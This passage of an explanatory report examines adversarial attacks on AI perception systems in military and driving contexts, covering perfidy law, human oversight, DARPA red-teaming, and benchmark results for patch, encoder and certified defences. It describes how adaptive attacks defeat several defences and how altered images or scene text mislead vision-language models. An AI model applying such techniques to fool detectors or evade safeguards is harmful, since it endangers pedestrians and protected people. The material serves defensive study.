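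In reply, they define reliance by what the system does. If a false sign makes an AI withhold an otherwise lawful attack, the AI has relied on the sign in the sense relevant to the ban, because it is carrying out a decision on behalf of humans. They base this on the ban's purpose, which is to keep signs of protection usable rather than to protect anyone's feelings of trust.

This reading fits the convoy case well. The defenders had handed the decision to a machine and died because it respected a medical sign. It would be strange if using the same codes were perfidy only when a sergeant, rather than software, read them. The textual objection still has some merit, because perfidy can be a war crime and criminal courts are usually reluctant to interpret words broadly against a defendant.

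The functional reading is harder to apply when there is no recognisable sign. White and colleagues imagine a signal that sounds like random noise to people but that an AI classifies as a medical convoy. They would treat it like a false emblem if the sender engineered it for that purpose. Researchers have done something similar in the laboratory with the altered image described earlier, which made a vision-language model label a tank as an ambulance. But the attacker in that experiment could read the model's answers, while an army would often know only that the enemy's system had not fired.

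A pattern that stops a military system from firing on a soldier can be lawful or unlawful, depending on how it affects the detector. If it makes the detector miss him, it works like camouflage, which is lawful. If it makes the detector label him as Red Cross staff, it may be perfidy once he attacks. A soldier who can't see the label may not know which effect the pattern has. Kwik thinks it would be easier to establish that the soldier intended to abuse the law if the soldier did know. Investigators might need access to both systems to find out.

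An attacker could also make an AI perceive dozens of civilians around a military base, so that striking the base would appear disproportionate. Using real people in this way is called human shielding and is illegal. Kwik's first instinct is that using imaginary people doesn't count as shielding, because it puts nobody in danger. But it may endanger real civilians later, if commanders who have been tricked start to doubt accurate reports of civilians.

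### Human control as a safeguard

In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue that people should keep control over the use of force because they can act as a "fail-safe". The title refers to an experiment in which slight changes to an image, which would not fool a person, made a neural network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. If an enemy made a weapon mistake a bus full of children for a military vehicle, an operator who saw the bus could call off the strike.

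This safeguard fails if the operator sees only the machine's output. If her screen shows just a map with a red marker and the words "enemy vehicle, 94%", she cannot tell the altered bus from a real armoured vehicle. Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also target systems that only advise humans, and can corrupt their explanations. In one study they cite, a classifier correctly identified a truck in an altered image, but its explanation highlighted only the cloudy sky. An operator who relied on such explanations might reject a correct classification or accept a false one.

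Operators may also trust the system too much. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that military institutions could depend too heavily on opaque AI. An operator's legal position is unclear if deceived software misleads them into ordering a strike. Kwik asks whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the software's advice, and whether the enemy could foresee that the operator would.

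Even an operator with a clear view would not catch every deception. Given enough time, a person would probably notice that a machine had mistaken a turtle for a rifle, but the false medical convoy's codes, movements and register entries could deceive a human who checked them. Human approval also tends to come before a strike, so a system that wrongly decides *not* to fire may never alert anyone. A rule that humans must approve each attack would therefore not have saved the defenders.

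Amoroso and colleagues support a proposal for weapons to automatically record, for each engagement, whether operators exercised the required control. If the record also included what the sensors captured and what the operator saw, it could help investigators determine whether someone had deceived the system.

Governments have not agreed on how much human control is needed. United States policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). On 4 September 2026, a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a final report that refers to "control and human judgment". Turkey stated for the record at a United Nations meeting that it did not read these words as requiring constant direct human control or adding to existing law.

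In November, a conference in Geneva failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave the expert group two more years to draft a text and postponed deciding whether the text will be binding.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out the sentry guns in Kwik's story and so remove the danger from the turtles, but it would not protect the passengers of a bus that a machine mistook for a tank.

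### What has been shown in practice

Kwik wrote in 2024 that the turtle massacre could happen with existing technology. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is more cautious. On its page for *SABER*, a programme that tests military AI against deception, it notes that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Researchers have mostly tested them in simulations or under conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, so DARPA considers the risks largely unknown. In the earlier tests, commercial cars resisted nearly every attack, which is a good reason not to assume that laboratory results will hold in the field.

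bdnews24 (2026) reports that armed forces have used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. It is less certain whether weapons have selected and attacked targets without human intervention. Amoroso and colleagues mention a report that a Turkish drone did so in Libya, but the United Nations and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of such weapons by August 2026, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026).

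Armies in Ukraine adapt to each other's detection software. Kwik describes how Ukraine built an acoustic system to locate low-flying Russian drones, Russia made the drones quieter, and Ukraine adjusted its algorithms. This shows that armies have a motive to counter such software and a habit of doing so, but muffling a drone is ordinary concealment and involves no protected people. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none exist, since an army that had deceived an enemy's AI, or whose own AI had been deceived, would have good reason to keep it secret.

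The United States has funded research on defences against such deception since at least 2019, when DARPA started its GARD programme. DARPA's SABER programme instead tests complete systems. DARPA announced in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that teams acting as the enemy would attack autonomous ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises over 24 months. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues that earlier work focused too much on the AI model, since an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

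DARPA plans to test ground vehicles for nine months and then drones. The work was still at an early stage in May 2026, when the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. DARPA has published no results showing how often such attacks succeed. Its descriptions of the programme also don't mention testing whether a system can be deceived about surrender, wounds or medical status, although Bastian lists casualty evacuation as one use for these vehicles.

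## Which defences hold up when the attacker knows about them?

A defence can stop every existing attack and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Researchers publish how their defences work, so attackers can study them. Success against older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will last.

Ad-YOLO is an early defence for person detectors. In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained YOLOv2 to recognise adversarial patches as another kind of object, so that it could report both the patch and the person wearing it. They then made new patches against the ordinary detector and against Ad-YOLO itself, and measured average precision for people, a score that rises as a detector finds more people and falls as it adds false boxes. The ordinary detector's score dropped from 88% to 34%, while Ad-YOLO's dropped only from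 87% to 80%.

But Ji and colleagues used the method of Thys and colleagues to make every patch, for both training and testing. When Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Ad-YOLO on patches made with the adversarial T-shirt method, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, its average precision was 8%. After they retrained it on a much more varied collection of patches, it still reached only 38%. Their set-up differed from the original, which may explain part of the gap, but Ad-YOLO had evidently learned to recognise only one family of patches.

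### Training on attacks

Adversarial training makes a model more resistant by attacking it throughout its training. The usual objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ],

where *x* is a training image, *y* the right answer, θ the model's adjustable values, *L* the size of its error and E the average over all training images. The inner part is the attacker's job: find the permitted change δ that does the most damage. The outer part is the trainer's job: adjust θ so that even this damage is small. In practice a program alternates between the two, attacking the current model, correcting it on the altered images and attacking again.

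An attacker gains little from knowing that a model has had adversarial training, because the training already assumes an attacker with full access. The weakness is that the model learns to resist the kinds of change used in training. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri rate the method's ability to cope with new attacks as low in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*.

Training a detector on attacked images also takes a lot of computation. In *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), one pass through a standard set of photographs took about 32 hours on ten graphics processors, and the training ran for ten passes. The detector lost nearly nine points of average precision on unaltered images and gained only about four on images with a patch.

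Later detectors have done better. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports very high scores for adversarially trained detectors on videos of people in two kinds of adversarial clothing, and perfect scores with an added image filter. But other researchers had made those clothes earlier, without these detectors in mind, and each score rests on 192 images. Multiple defences failed, however, in the physical tests reported in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025). *PBCAT* (2025) points out that most defences target patches, which are the simplest kind of physical attack.

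### Cleaning the image and removing the patch

Cleaning the image is the easiest defence to add, because the detector itself stays the same. A program slightly compresses or blurs each image before the detector processes it, in the hope of destroying the fine detail an attack depends on while leaving people recognisable.

Patch removal instead targets one area of the image. In SAC, Liu, Levine and colleagues' defence, a small network first marks each pixel that seems to belong to a patch. A second program fills gaps in the marked area by covering every square that nearly matches it. SAC then blacks out the whole area and passes the image to the detector. The filling step guarantees that the black area covers the entire patch if the patch is a square of a size the designers allowed for and the first network's error stays within a set limit. With a limit of 20%, for example, the network can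 get up to 2,000 pixels wrong for a patch of 10,000 pixels.

The table shows average precision across all kinds of object on 1,000 photographs. In the last column, the attacker designed the patch to defeat the defence as well as the detector.

| Defence | No patch | Patch, ordinary attack | Patch, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
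| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Blurring | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Smoothing of sharp detail (LGS) | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Compression recovered about two-thirds of the 34.6 points the detector lost to the patch in an ordinary attack, but only about a tenth in an adaptive attack. A buyer who saw only the ordinary-attack result would think compression was a good defence.

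SAC lost one point, largely because its designers had trained the marking network on attacks against itself. Without that training and the filling step, SAC scored 18.7 under adaptive attack. The designers also tested SAC on 138 photographs of printed patches that make a detector report something that isn't there. The patches succeeded in 11 photographs (8%) without the defence and 3 (2%) with it.

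### Eleven defences on the same test

Researchers usually test a defence on attacks they chose themselves, so published scores are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues built a common test for person detection. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, then added these to photographs to produce 94,000 images. The attacker always had full access to the detector. They compared 11 defences, including two certified ones, which the next section covers.

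The table ranks the other nine defences by average precision in detecting people. The last column gives each defence's worst result for any combination of detector and attack.

| Defence | What it looks for | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Areas unlike ordinary images | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Areas that don't belong in the scene | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Patches it has learned to detect | 75.9 | 46.9 |
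| LGS | Sharp changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | Patches, as an extra kind of object | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Pixels that seem to belong to a patch | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually dense information | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Abnormally strong reactions inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Areas that an image generator finds unlikely | 56.2 | 12.0 |
| None | | 30.7 | |

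The top three are nearly tied on average, but NutNet is clearly ahead in the worst case, which matters more when someone is choosing the attack. It is also fast, taking 71 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph moves about a metre. PAD takes about 30 seconds, during which the same car moves about 400 metres. Yet Lopez Pellicer and colleagues gave PAD a perfect score on a scale that includes real-time response and low computing needs. They based their scores on what each paper reported and on their own knowledge of the designs, and PAD's score should make readers wary of such ratings.

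How accurately a defence located patches did not reliably predict how well it protected the person. NAPGuard located patches far more precisely than any other defence, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, left the fewest successful attacks.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, are harder to defend against. SAC did not improve detectors' scores against one such method, and NutNet improved them by only 7 points, compared with 31 to 38 points against three more garish ones. However, the natural-looking patches did little damage, so there was less for a defence to restore. With no defence, detectors scored 73 against that method and between 34 and 44 against the garish ones. With NutNet, they scored higher against the natural-looking patches (80.5) than against any of the garish kinds (68.0 to 80.2).

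The researchers then photographed 30 printed patches from 3 to 9 metres away. Defences that had done well on image files mostly did well here too, but PAD fell behind many of the others because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them, so the detector missed them. This failure is especially dangerous because it could hide a pedestrian even when nobody has attacked the system.

### What changed under adaptive attack

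Zheng and colleagues bypassed many defences by designing patches to defeat each one. SAC was easy to bypass, although it had lost only one point when its designers, Liu, Levine and colleagues, tested it against the strongest adaptive attack they could find. An adaptive test therefore shows that a defence survived one informed attacker, which doesn't prove that every attacker would fail.

The ranking also changed. PAD held up best among the defences that search for patches, and DIFFender, which came last on the ordinary test, was less affected than NutNet, which had come first. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's large, complex model and DIFFender's random steps, both of which make an effective attack hard to calculate. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that defences of this sort can give "a false sense of security", because an attack may exist even if the usual methods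 fail to find it.

Jedi and Zmask should hold up better because they look for properties that patches seem to need to work, so an attacker who removes those properties also weakens the patch. LGS looks for a property that only some patches have, and was easier to get round. However, Jedi and Zmask scored below 60 even on the ordinary test. None of the nine defences was all three of fast, accurate and resistant to informed attackers.

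Retraining the defences on more varied examples helped, even against kinds of patch missing from those examples. On one such kind, SAC's score rose from 4 to 71 and NAPGuard's from 52 to 73, but Ad-YOLO's rose only from 18 to 22.

Speed remains a problem on small computers like those a drone might carry. *PatchBlock* (2026), another patch-removal defence, took 0.33 seconds on a powerful laptop and 1.38 seconds on a small embedded computer, presumably per image. The paper calls this feasible for real-time use, but a car at 30 mph moves more than 18 metres in 1.38 seconds.

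### Comparing sensors

A system can also check for contradictions between sources. To compare sensors, it lists the objects each one detects, matches objects across the lists by location, and treats any object that appears on only one list as suspicious. How the system responds to a suspicious object matters more than the comparison itself.

Suppose a pattern makes the camera miss a pedestrian in 60% of frames, while the LiDAR, which the pattern doesn't affect, misses her in 5%. If the misses are independent, a system that accepts a detection from either sensor finds her in 97% of frames. A system that requires both to agree, as Autoware did in the LiDAR tests, finds her in 38%, less often than the camera alone.

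An attacker who knows that the system compares two sensors has to fool both at the same place and time, which is harder than fooling one. But a system that accepts detections from either sensor is easier to stop with a phantom object, because the attacker only has to fool one of them. AD²'s detector, described earlier, makes the same kind of comparison between overlapping cameras.

### Checking consistency over time

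A consistency check uses earlier frames to predict what should come next and flags anything physically implausible. A pedestrian in the middle of an open road can't vanish between two frames, and a vehicle can't become a bicycle and then a vehicle again. Such a check might have detected a problem in Tempe, where the software's labels kept changing.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe several defences. One compares a traffic sign with past images of the same place, and it stopped every recent attack in its tests. Another, which detects false sensor signals on drones, recovered in 92% of cases but added 15% to the computing load. These figures come from the original developers. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues caution that nobody has tested such systems across the full range of real conditions.

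The method for signs would not protect people, because old images of a street don't show who is crossing it now. A check over time also needs a correct earlier observation to compare against. If an attack hides a pedestrian from the moment she comes into range, the system never detects her, so her absence doesn't contradict anything it has recorded.

### Handing over to a person

When the evidence conflicts, a system can ask a person to decide. It should first do whatever is safest, such as slowing down, and then show the person the original images alongside its own conclusion. According to Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, one basic requirement for any defence is that operators can understand its outputs.

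False alarms limit how often a system can hand over to a person. A check that wrongly flags one ordinary frame in a thousand raises 72 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second, and few people would keep taking them seriously. Waiting until the conflict has lasted ten frames would remove many of these, but it would delay the alarm by half a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels nearly 7 metres. In Tempe the operator had 0.2 seconds between the alarm and the impact. Handing over works much better for decisions that can wait, such as reading a scan or checking someone's age, than for driving.

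It also fails silently if the attack leaves no contradiction, because the system then has no reason to ask.

### More robust image encoders

Vision-language models need other defences because attacks on them often change the whole image slightly, leaving no patch to remove. One approach applies adversarial training to the image encoder and leaves the language model unchanged. FARE, for example, trains the encoder to produce nearly the same numbers for an altered image as for the original.

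In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) compared FARE and a similar method, TeCoA, with their own defence of the same name, which needs no training. PDA rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simple questions about visible facts. The model answers all 15, a second language model combines the answers for each version, and a vote among the five results decides the final answer. The idea is that an alteration designed to spoil the answer to one question may not spoil the answers to others.

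The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, when the attacker had full access to it. The changes to the images were very small.

| Defence | Questions about photographs, unaltered | Altered | Recognising objects, unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| TeCoA | 78.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| FARE | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
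| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

The robust encoders lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 3 to 8 points. PDA didn't lower accuracy, but it slowed the model down. On a larger version of the model, an answer took 15.5 seconds with PDA rather than 4.5, though the quickest variant took only 5.5. FARE recognised objects in altered images better than PDA on that larger model, by 62.5% to 56.6%.

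Xu and colleagues then attacked PDA with methods that took account of its rewording and splitting. Accuracy on questions fell only slightly, from 75% to between 70% and 74%. There are two reasons to doubt that this was a severe test. First, the attack that took account of both steps did less damage than the one that took account of splitting alone, although an attacker who knows more should do at least as well. Second, their strongest attack still left the undefended model with 39% accuracy, whereas *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports 0% for LLaVA-1.5 under attack on the same benchmark.

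PDA also raised the scores of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini by 5 to 10 points on images altered to fool LLaVA. Some or all of this gain may not come from resisting the attack, since PDA also made LLaVA 13 points better at recognising objects in unaltered images. The comparison doesn't include the commercial models' scores on unaltered images, which would settle the question.

Other defences that are applied at the time of use are equally hard to rank. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found that defences with fixed settings break down once the attack is stronger than their designers prepared for. The accuracy of one fell to single digits and then almost to zero as the attack strengthened. Results also depend on the images. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), the paper's own defence and a rival, R-TPT, both kept about 60% accuracy on one attacked dataset, but on another the paper's defence scored 29% and R-TPT scored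 58%.

Much heavier adversarial training gives better protection. McDonald and colleagues report that LLaVA with FARE answered 23% of questions correctly under attack, while Delta2, a version trained adversarially from the start, answered 61%. Attacks on Delta2 also became visible. To make it call a football a cube, the attacker had to change the picture until the ball looked like a cube. This matters for the attacks on honest models described earlier, because they depend on the user and the model perceiving different things.

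### Does longer reasoning help?

In earlier tests on commercial models, longer reasoning did not reliably help against altered images. McDonald and colleagues suggest this is because reasoning helps only if the image encoder still gives the model accurate information. They asked five models to classify 200 altered images, with and without writing out their reasoning first.

| Model | Answer only | With reasoning |
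|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (90B) | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 13.0% | 18.0% |

Only the two models with robust encoders improved by a statistically significant amount. But reasoning corrected a net 19 images for LLaVA with FARE and 13 for ordinary LLaVA, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Better evidence comes from a newer reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, which the researchers tested 30 times at each setting. Thousands of extra words of reasoning helped it significantly only after the researchers had made its encoder more robust.

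Delta2's result also has a simpler possible explanation. Before it used reasoning, it classified 62% of both the altered and unaltered images correctly, so the attacks, which weren't designed for it, had already failed. Reasoning then helped about as much as it does on ordinary images.

Reasoning alone offers little protection against an attacker with full access to the model. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), altered images cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons in words, from 42% to 9%. They cut the accuracy of a model that reasons in internal numbers from 72% to 0.3%.

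### Which failure does each defence address?

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that no single defence covers every attack. The table shows how this applies to the three ways a morally relevant feature can fail to govern a decision.

| Defence | Person missed | Person mislabelled | Person recognised but overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
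| Adversarial training, robust encoders | Helps against attacks like those in training | Same | Little direct help |
| Patch removal | Helps, but may erase the person | Helps | Only if it also removes signs, including useful ones |
| Cleaning the image | Helps until the attacker adapts | Same | No, since lettering stays legible |
| Comparing sensors | Helps if either sensor's detection counts | Shows that something is there, but perhaps not what | No |
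| Checking over time | Helps if the system detected her earlier | Helps if the label changes | No, since the sign stays the same |
| Handing over to a person | Only if a check raises an alarm | Same | Only if a check compares the plan with the scene |

The last column is the weakest. Telling a model to ignore text in a scene worked well for one model in the fruit-sorting test, where the attacker only printed a note. McDonald and colleagues tried a similar instruction against an attacker who also altered the pixels. The instruction helped only Delta2, and only when the researchers had already written the start of a correct answer for the model.

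A check on the plan may be more promising, because in these cases perception has worked. Before acting, a car could compare its intended path with a list of the people around it and reject any path that leads into them. This would have stopped DriveLM's turn towards the pedestrians it had identified. The list should come from a separate detector that doesn't process text, so that the words on a sign can't stop it from reporting someone. An adversarial pattern could still fool this detector, but the attacker would then need a sign for one model and a pattern for the other, both working at the same moment.

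## What can be proved about a model's resistance to attack?

The defences in the previous section might each fail against a cleverer attacker. For some models, researchers can prove that no attack within a stated limit will change the output on a given image, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. They call such a proof a certificate. For a classifier *f*, an image *x* and a limit ε, it establishes that

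*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Each certificate covers one image, so researchers report the share of test images, or of objects in them, that receive a certificate. This share is a lower bound on how well a model resists attack, because a model may be safe on an image even if no one can prove it. Testing with real attacks gives an upper bound.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

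Randomized smoothing works with almost any model. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has the model classify them all, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution, and a larger standard deviation (σ) means stronger noise.

Suppose the model labels at least a fraction *p* of the noisy copies "pedestrian", where *p* is more than half. An attacker who adds δ to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. Most of the copies the model now receives could have come from the original image, so its answers can't all change.

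To find out how many can change, assume the worst. The set of images that the model labels "pedestrian" could have any shape, but the attacker gains most if it has a flat edge at right angles to δ and the shift pushes the cloud straight across that edge. The edge then lies σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from the centre of the original cloud, where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution falls. After the shift, the share of copies still labelled "pedestrian" is at least

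Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

So "pedestrian" wins the vote for every change smaller than *R*. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28 and *R* is about 0.64. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give a more general formula that also uses the runner-up's share of the vote. If the runner-up gets at most 2% and *p* is still 0.9, *R* rises to about 0.83.

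In practice, we have to estimate *p* from a limited number of votes, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ is 0.5. Raising the radius to 1.9 takes 100,000 unanimous votes. Stronger noise increases the radius for a given *p*, but it makes the image harder to recognise, which tends to lower *p*.

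### How small is the guaranteed limit?

The radius measures the total change to an image: square the change to every value, add up the squares and take the square root. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over all of them, a total change of 0.64 allows each value to move by

0.64 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0017,

or about 0.4 of one brightness level in 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.7, which already exceeds the limit.

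A patterned shirt changes the image by far more than the certified radius. If the shirt fills 50 by 50 pixels and changes each color value there by half the scale, the total change is about 43, nearly 70 times the radius. The certificate is still valid, but it doesn't cover a change that large, so we can't use it to predict whether the shirt would fool the model.

Smoothing is better suited to faint changes spread over a whole image file, such as those that made models mistake one drug for another, but even there the radius is small. In the benchmark in the first section, an attacker could change each value by up to 8 levels in 255. Changing every value by that much in an image of this size adds up to about 12, or 19 times the radius.

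### The first certificates against patches

For patch attacks, a more useful limit is the size of the area the attacker controls. The attacker may print anything inside one square of a given size and put it anywhere in the image, but can't change anything outside it.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) proposed the first certified defence of this kind, after showing that two uncertified defences failed against attacks designed to get around them. One was LGS, the smoothing defence from the previous section. With a patch covering about 2% of the image, a classifier protected by LGS was 78% accurate against an ordinary attack but only 14% accurate when the attack took LGS into account. With the other defence, digital watermarking, accuracy fell from 56% to 13%. Accuracy fell this far even though the attacker could put patches only in the corners of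 the image, which made the test easier for the defences.

Their certificate works by tracking ranges instead of single values. A pixel under the patch could have any value from 0 to 1, while every other pixel keeps its known value. Suppose pixel *a* is under the patch and pixel *b*, outside it, has the value 0.8. In a toy model with two scores, the calculation is

pedestrian: 0.5*a* + 2*b*, between 1.6 and 2.1,

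background: *a* + 0.5*b*, between 0.4 and 1.4.

The lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is higher than the highest possible score for "background", so nothing printed on the patch can change the answer. Proving this for a real network means repeating the calculation through all its layers.

The method overestimates what an attacker can do, because it compares the pedestrian score for *a* = 0 with the background score for *a* = 1, although *a* can't have both values at once. These overestimates grow from layer to layer, so a network usually needs special training before the method can certify much. The program also has to check every position of the patch, and a patch 42 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide has 183², or 33,489, possible positions.

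### DetectorGuard: a second model that raises an alarm

An object detector is harder to certify than a classifier because it outputs a whole list of boxes. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) concentrates on attacks that hide an object. It leaves the ordinary detector unchanged and adds a second model that roughly maps where objects are.

1. The second model divides the image into overlapping regions 33 pixels wide and computes evidence for objects from each region separately. A patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most 8 by 8 of these regions, out of 48 by 48 in a square image.
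2. The model sets any negative evidence to zero. The attacker can therefore erase the evidence from the affected regions, but can't use them to cancel evidence from elsewhere.
3. The model adds up the evidence around each location and marks the places where it is strong.
4. The program compares this map with the ordinary detector's boxes. If a cluster of marked places has no box over it, the program raises an alarm. If there is a box but no marked place, it trusts the detector.

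To certify a pedestrian, the researchers erase all the evidence a patch could affect and check whether enough remains to form a cluster. They repeat this for every position of the patch. If a cluster always remains, then whatever the attacker does with the patch, either the detector puts a box over some part of the pedestrian or the alarm goes off.

The second model often misses objects, but the program then relies on the ordinary detector, so the defence lowered average precision in normal use by less than one percentage point. However, when combined with the detector YOLOv4, it raised a false alarm on 1.7% of unaltered images from KITTI, a driving dataset. At 20 frames per second, that would be about 1,200 false alarms an hour. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could return control to the driver after an alarm, but this would hardly be practical at that rate.

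### ObjectSeeker: looking at part of the picture

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for recovering the hidden object instead of raising an alarm. The method requires no second model and no prior knowledge of the patch's size, shape or position.

1. The program draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the program blacks out one part at a time, which gives 120 masked images.
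2. The ordinary detector processes the original image and all the masked ones. Unless the patch is very large, some lines don't cross it, so some masked images contain no trace of it.
3. The program discards a box from a masked image if a box with the same label in the original image covers more than 60% of it. This removes duplicates.
4. It merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and adds them to the detector's original list.

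The attacker can't affect a box that the detector finds in a patch-free image. They might try to have it discarded as a duplicate, but that requires another box with the same label over most of it, and that box would usually cover part of the pedestrian too. If her true box has area *G*, and the box from the masked image has area *M*, of which *O* lies outside hers, then some box in the final list covers more than

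(0.6*M* − *O*) / *G*

of her true box. For *G* = 100, *M* = 50 and *O* = 5, that is 25%. If the result is zero or less, this box proves nothing and the program has to look for another one.

To certify an object, the researchers check that such a box exists for every permitted position of the patch. The defence can run when the patch's size is unknown, but the proof requires assuming a size. No proof can cover a patch of unlimited size, because the patch could hide the whole scene.

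### How many road users are protected?

The table shows the share of cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the KITTI images that each defence could certify against a single square patch. The first row comes from the DetectorGuard paper and the others from the ObjectSeeker paper, which defines "near" and "far" slightly differently.

| Defence and detector | Patch size (share of image) | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
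|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, YOLOv4 | 0.6% | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
| DetectorGuard, YOLOR | 1% | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| ObjectSeeker, YOLOR | 1% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| ObjectSeeker, Swin | 1% | 68.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% |

ObjectSeeker offers substantial protection against a pattern on a distant billboard but little against one on a pedestrian's clothes. The last column applies to adversarial shirts, and even 10% is optimistic because a shirt on someone near the car can fill much more than 1% of the image. In the researchers' tests on everyday photographs, the certified share fell as patches on objects grew.

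Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because about 45% of the objects in the KITTI images are smaller than the patch in the first row, so the patch could cover them completely. The proofs also assume that the attacker can give each pixel any value, which a printed patch cannot do in changing light. An object without a certificate may therefore still be safe from any real attack.

The figures combine all three kinds of road user. The rate for pedestrians alone is probably lower, because most of them take up fewer pixels than a car, and Xiang and Mittal found that larger objects are much easier to certify. The rate would then be lower for children than for adults at the same distance, although neither study measured this.

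The standard for success is also low. An object counts as detected if a box touches any part of it. Even a box around the entire image would count, though a car could use it only to determine that a pedestrian is present, not where. When Xiang and colleagues averaged their results over stricter requirements, in which the box had to cover up to 90% of the object, the certified share on everyday photographs fell from 59% to 35% for distant patches and from 18% to 4% for patches on the object.

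Two people in patterned shirts are enough to break a defence's assumption of a single patch, and two patches are harder to defend against than one, even if their total area is the same. With two patches of 0.5% each, ObjectSeeker certified 5% of objects in everyday photographs when the patches were on the object. The researchers checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so this isn't a full proof. To remove both patches, the program has to combine masks, and 40 masks give 1,600 ordered pairs and 64,000 triples. Zheng and colleagues say certified defences in general are limited because the size and number of patches must be fixed in advance.

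### What does a guarantee cost in speed?

DetectorGuard adds almost no delay if its two models run at the same time on separate graphics processors. On KITTI images, it took 56.2 milliseconds, compared with 55.8 for the detector alone. On one processor, it takes about twice as long as the detector alone.

Standard ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image. With 10 lines in each direction instead of 30, it took 771 milliseconds on one processor, during which a car at 30 mph moves about 10 metres. Eight processors and smaller images reduced the time to 40 milliseconds, fast enough for 25 frames per second, with almost no loss of certified objects. Even smaller images lowered the certified share from 58% to 41%.

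In *PatchCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied the same trade-off for image classifiers, which label a whole picture instead of finding objects in it. One kind of defence, like DetectorGuard's second model, computes each feature from a small region of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. It is fast but less accurate, because the model doesn't combine distant parts of the image early on. PatchGuard, an early example, labelled 54.6% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with over 80% for standard models.

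The other kind, like ObjectSeeker, covers parts of the image and runs a full model on each version. PatchCleanser, the leading example, loses only about one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images, but these defences often need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model.

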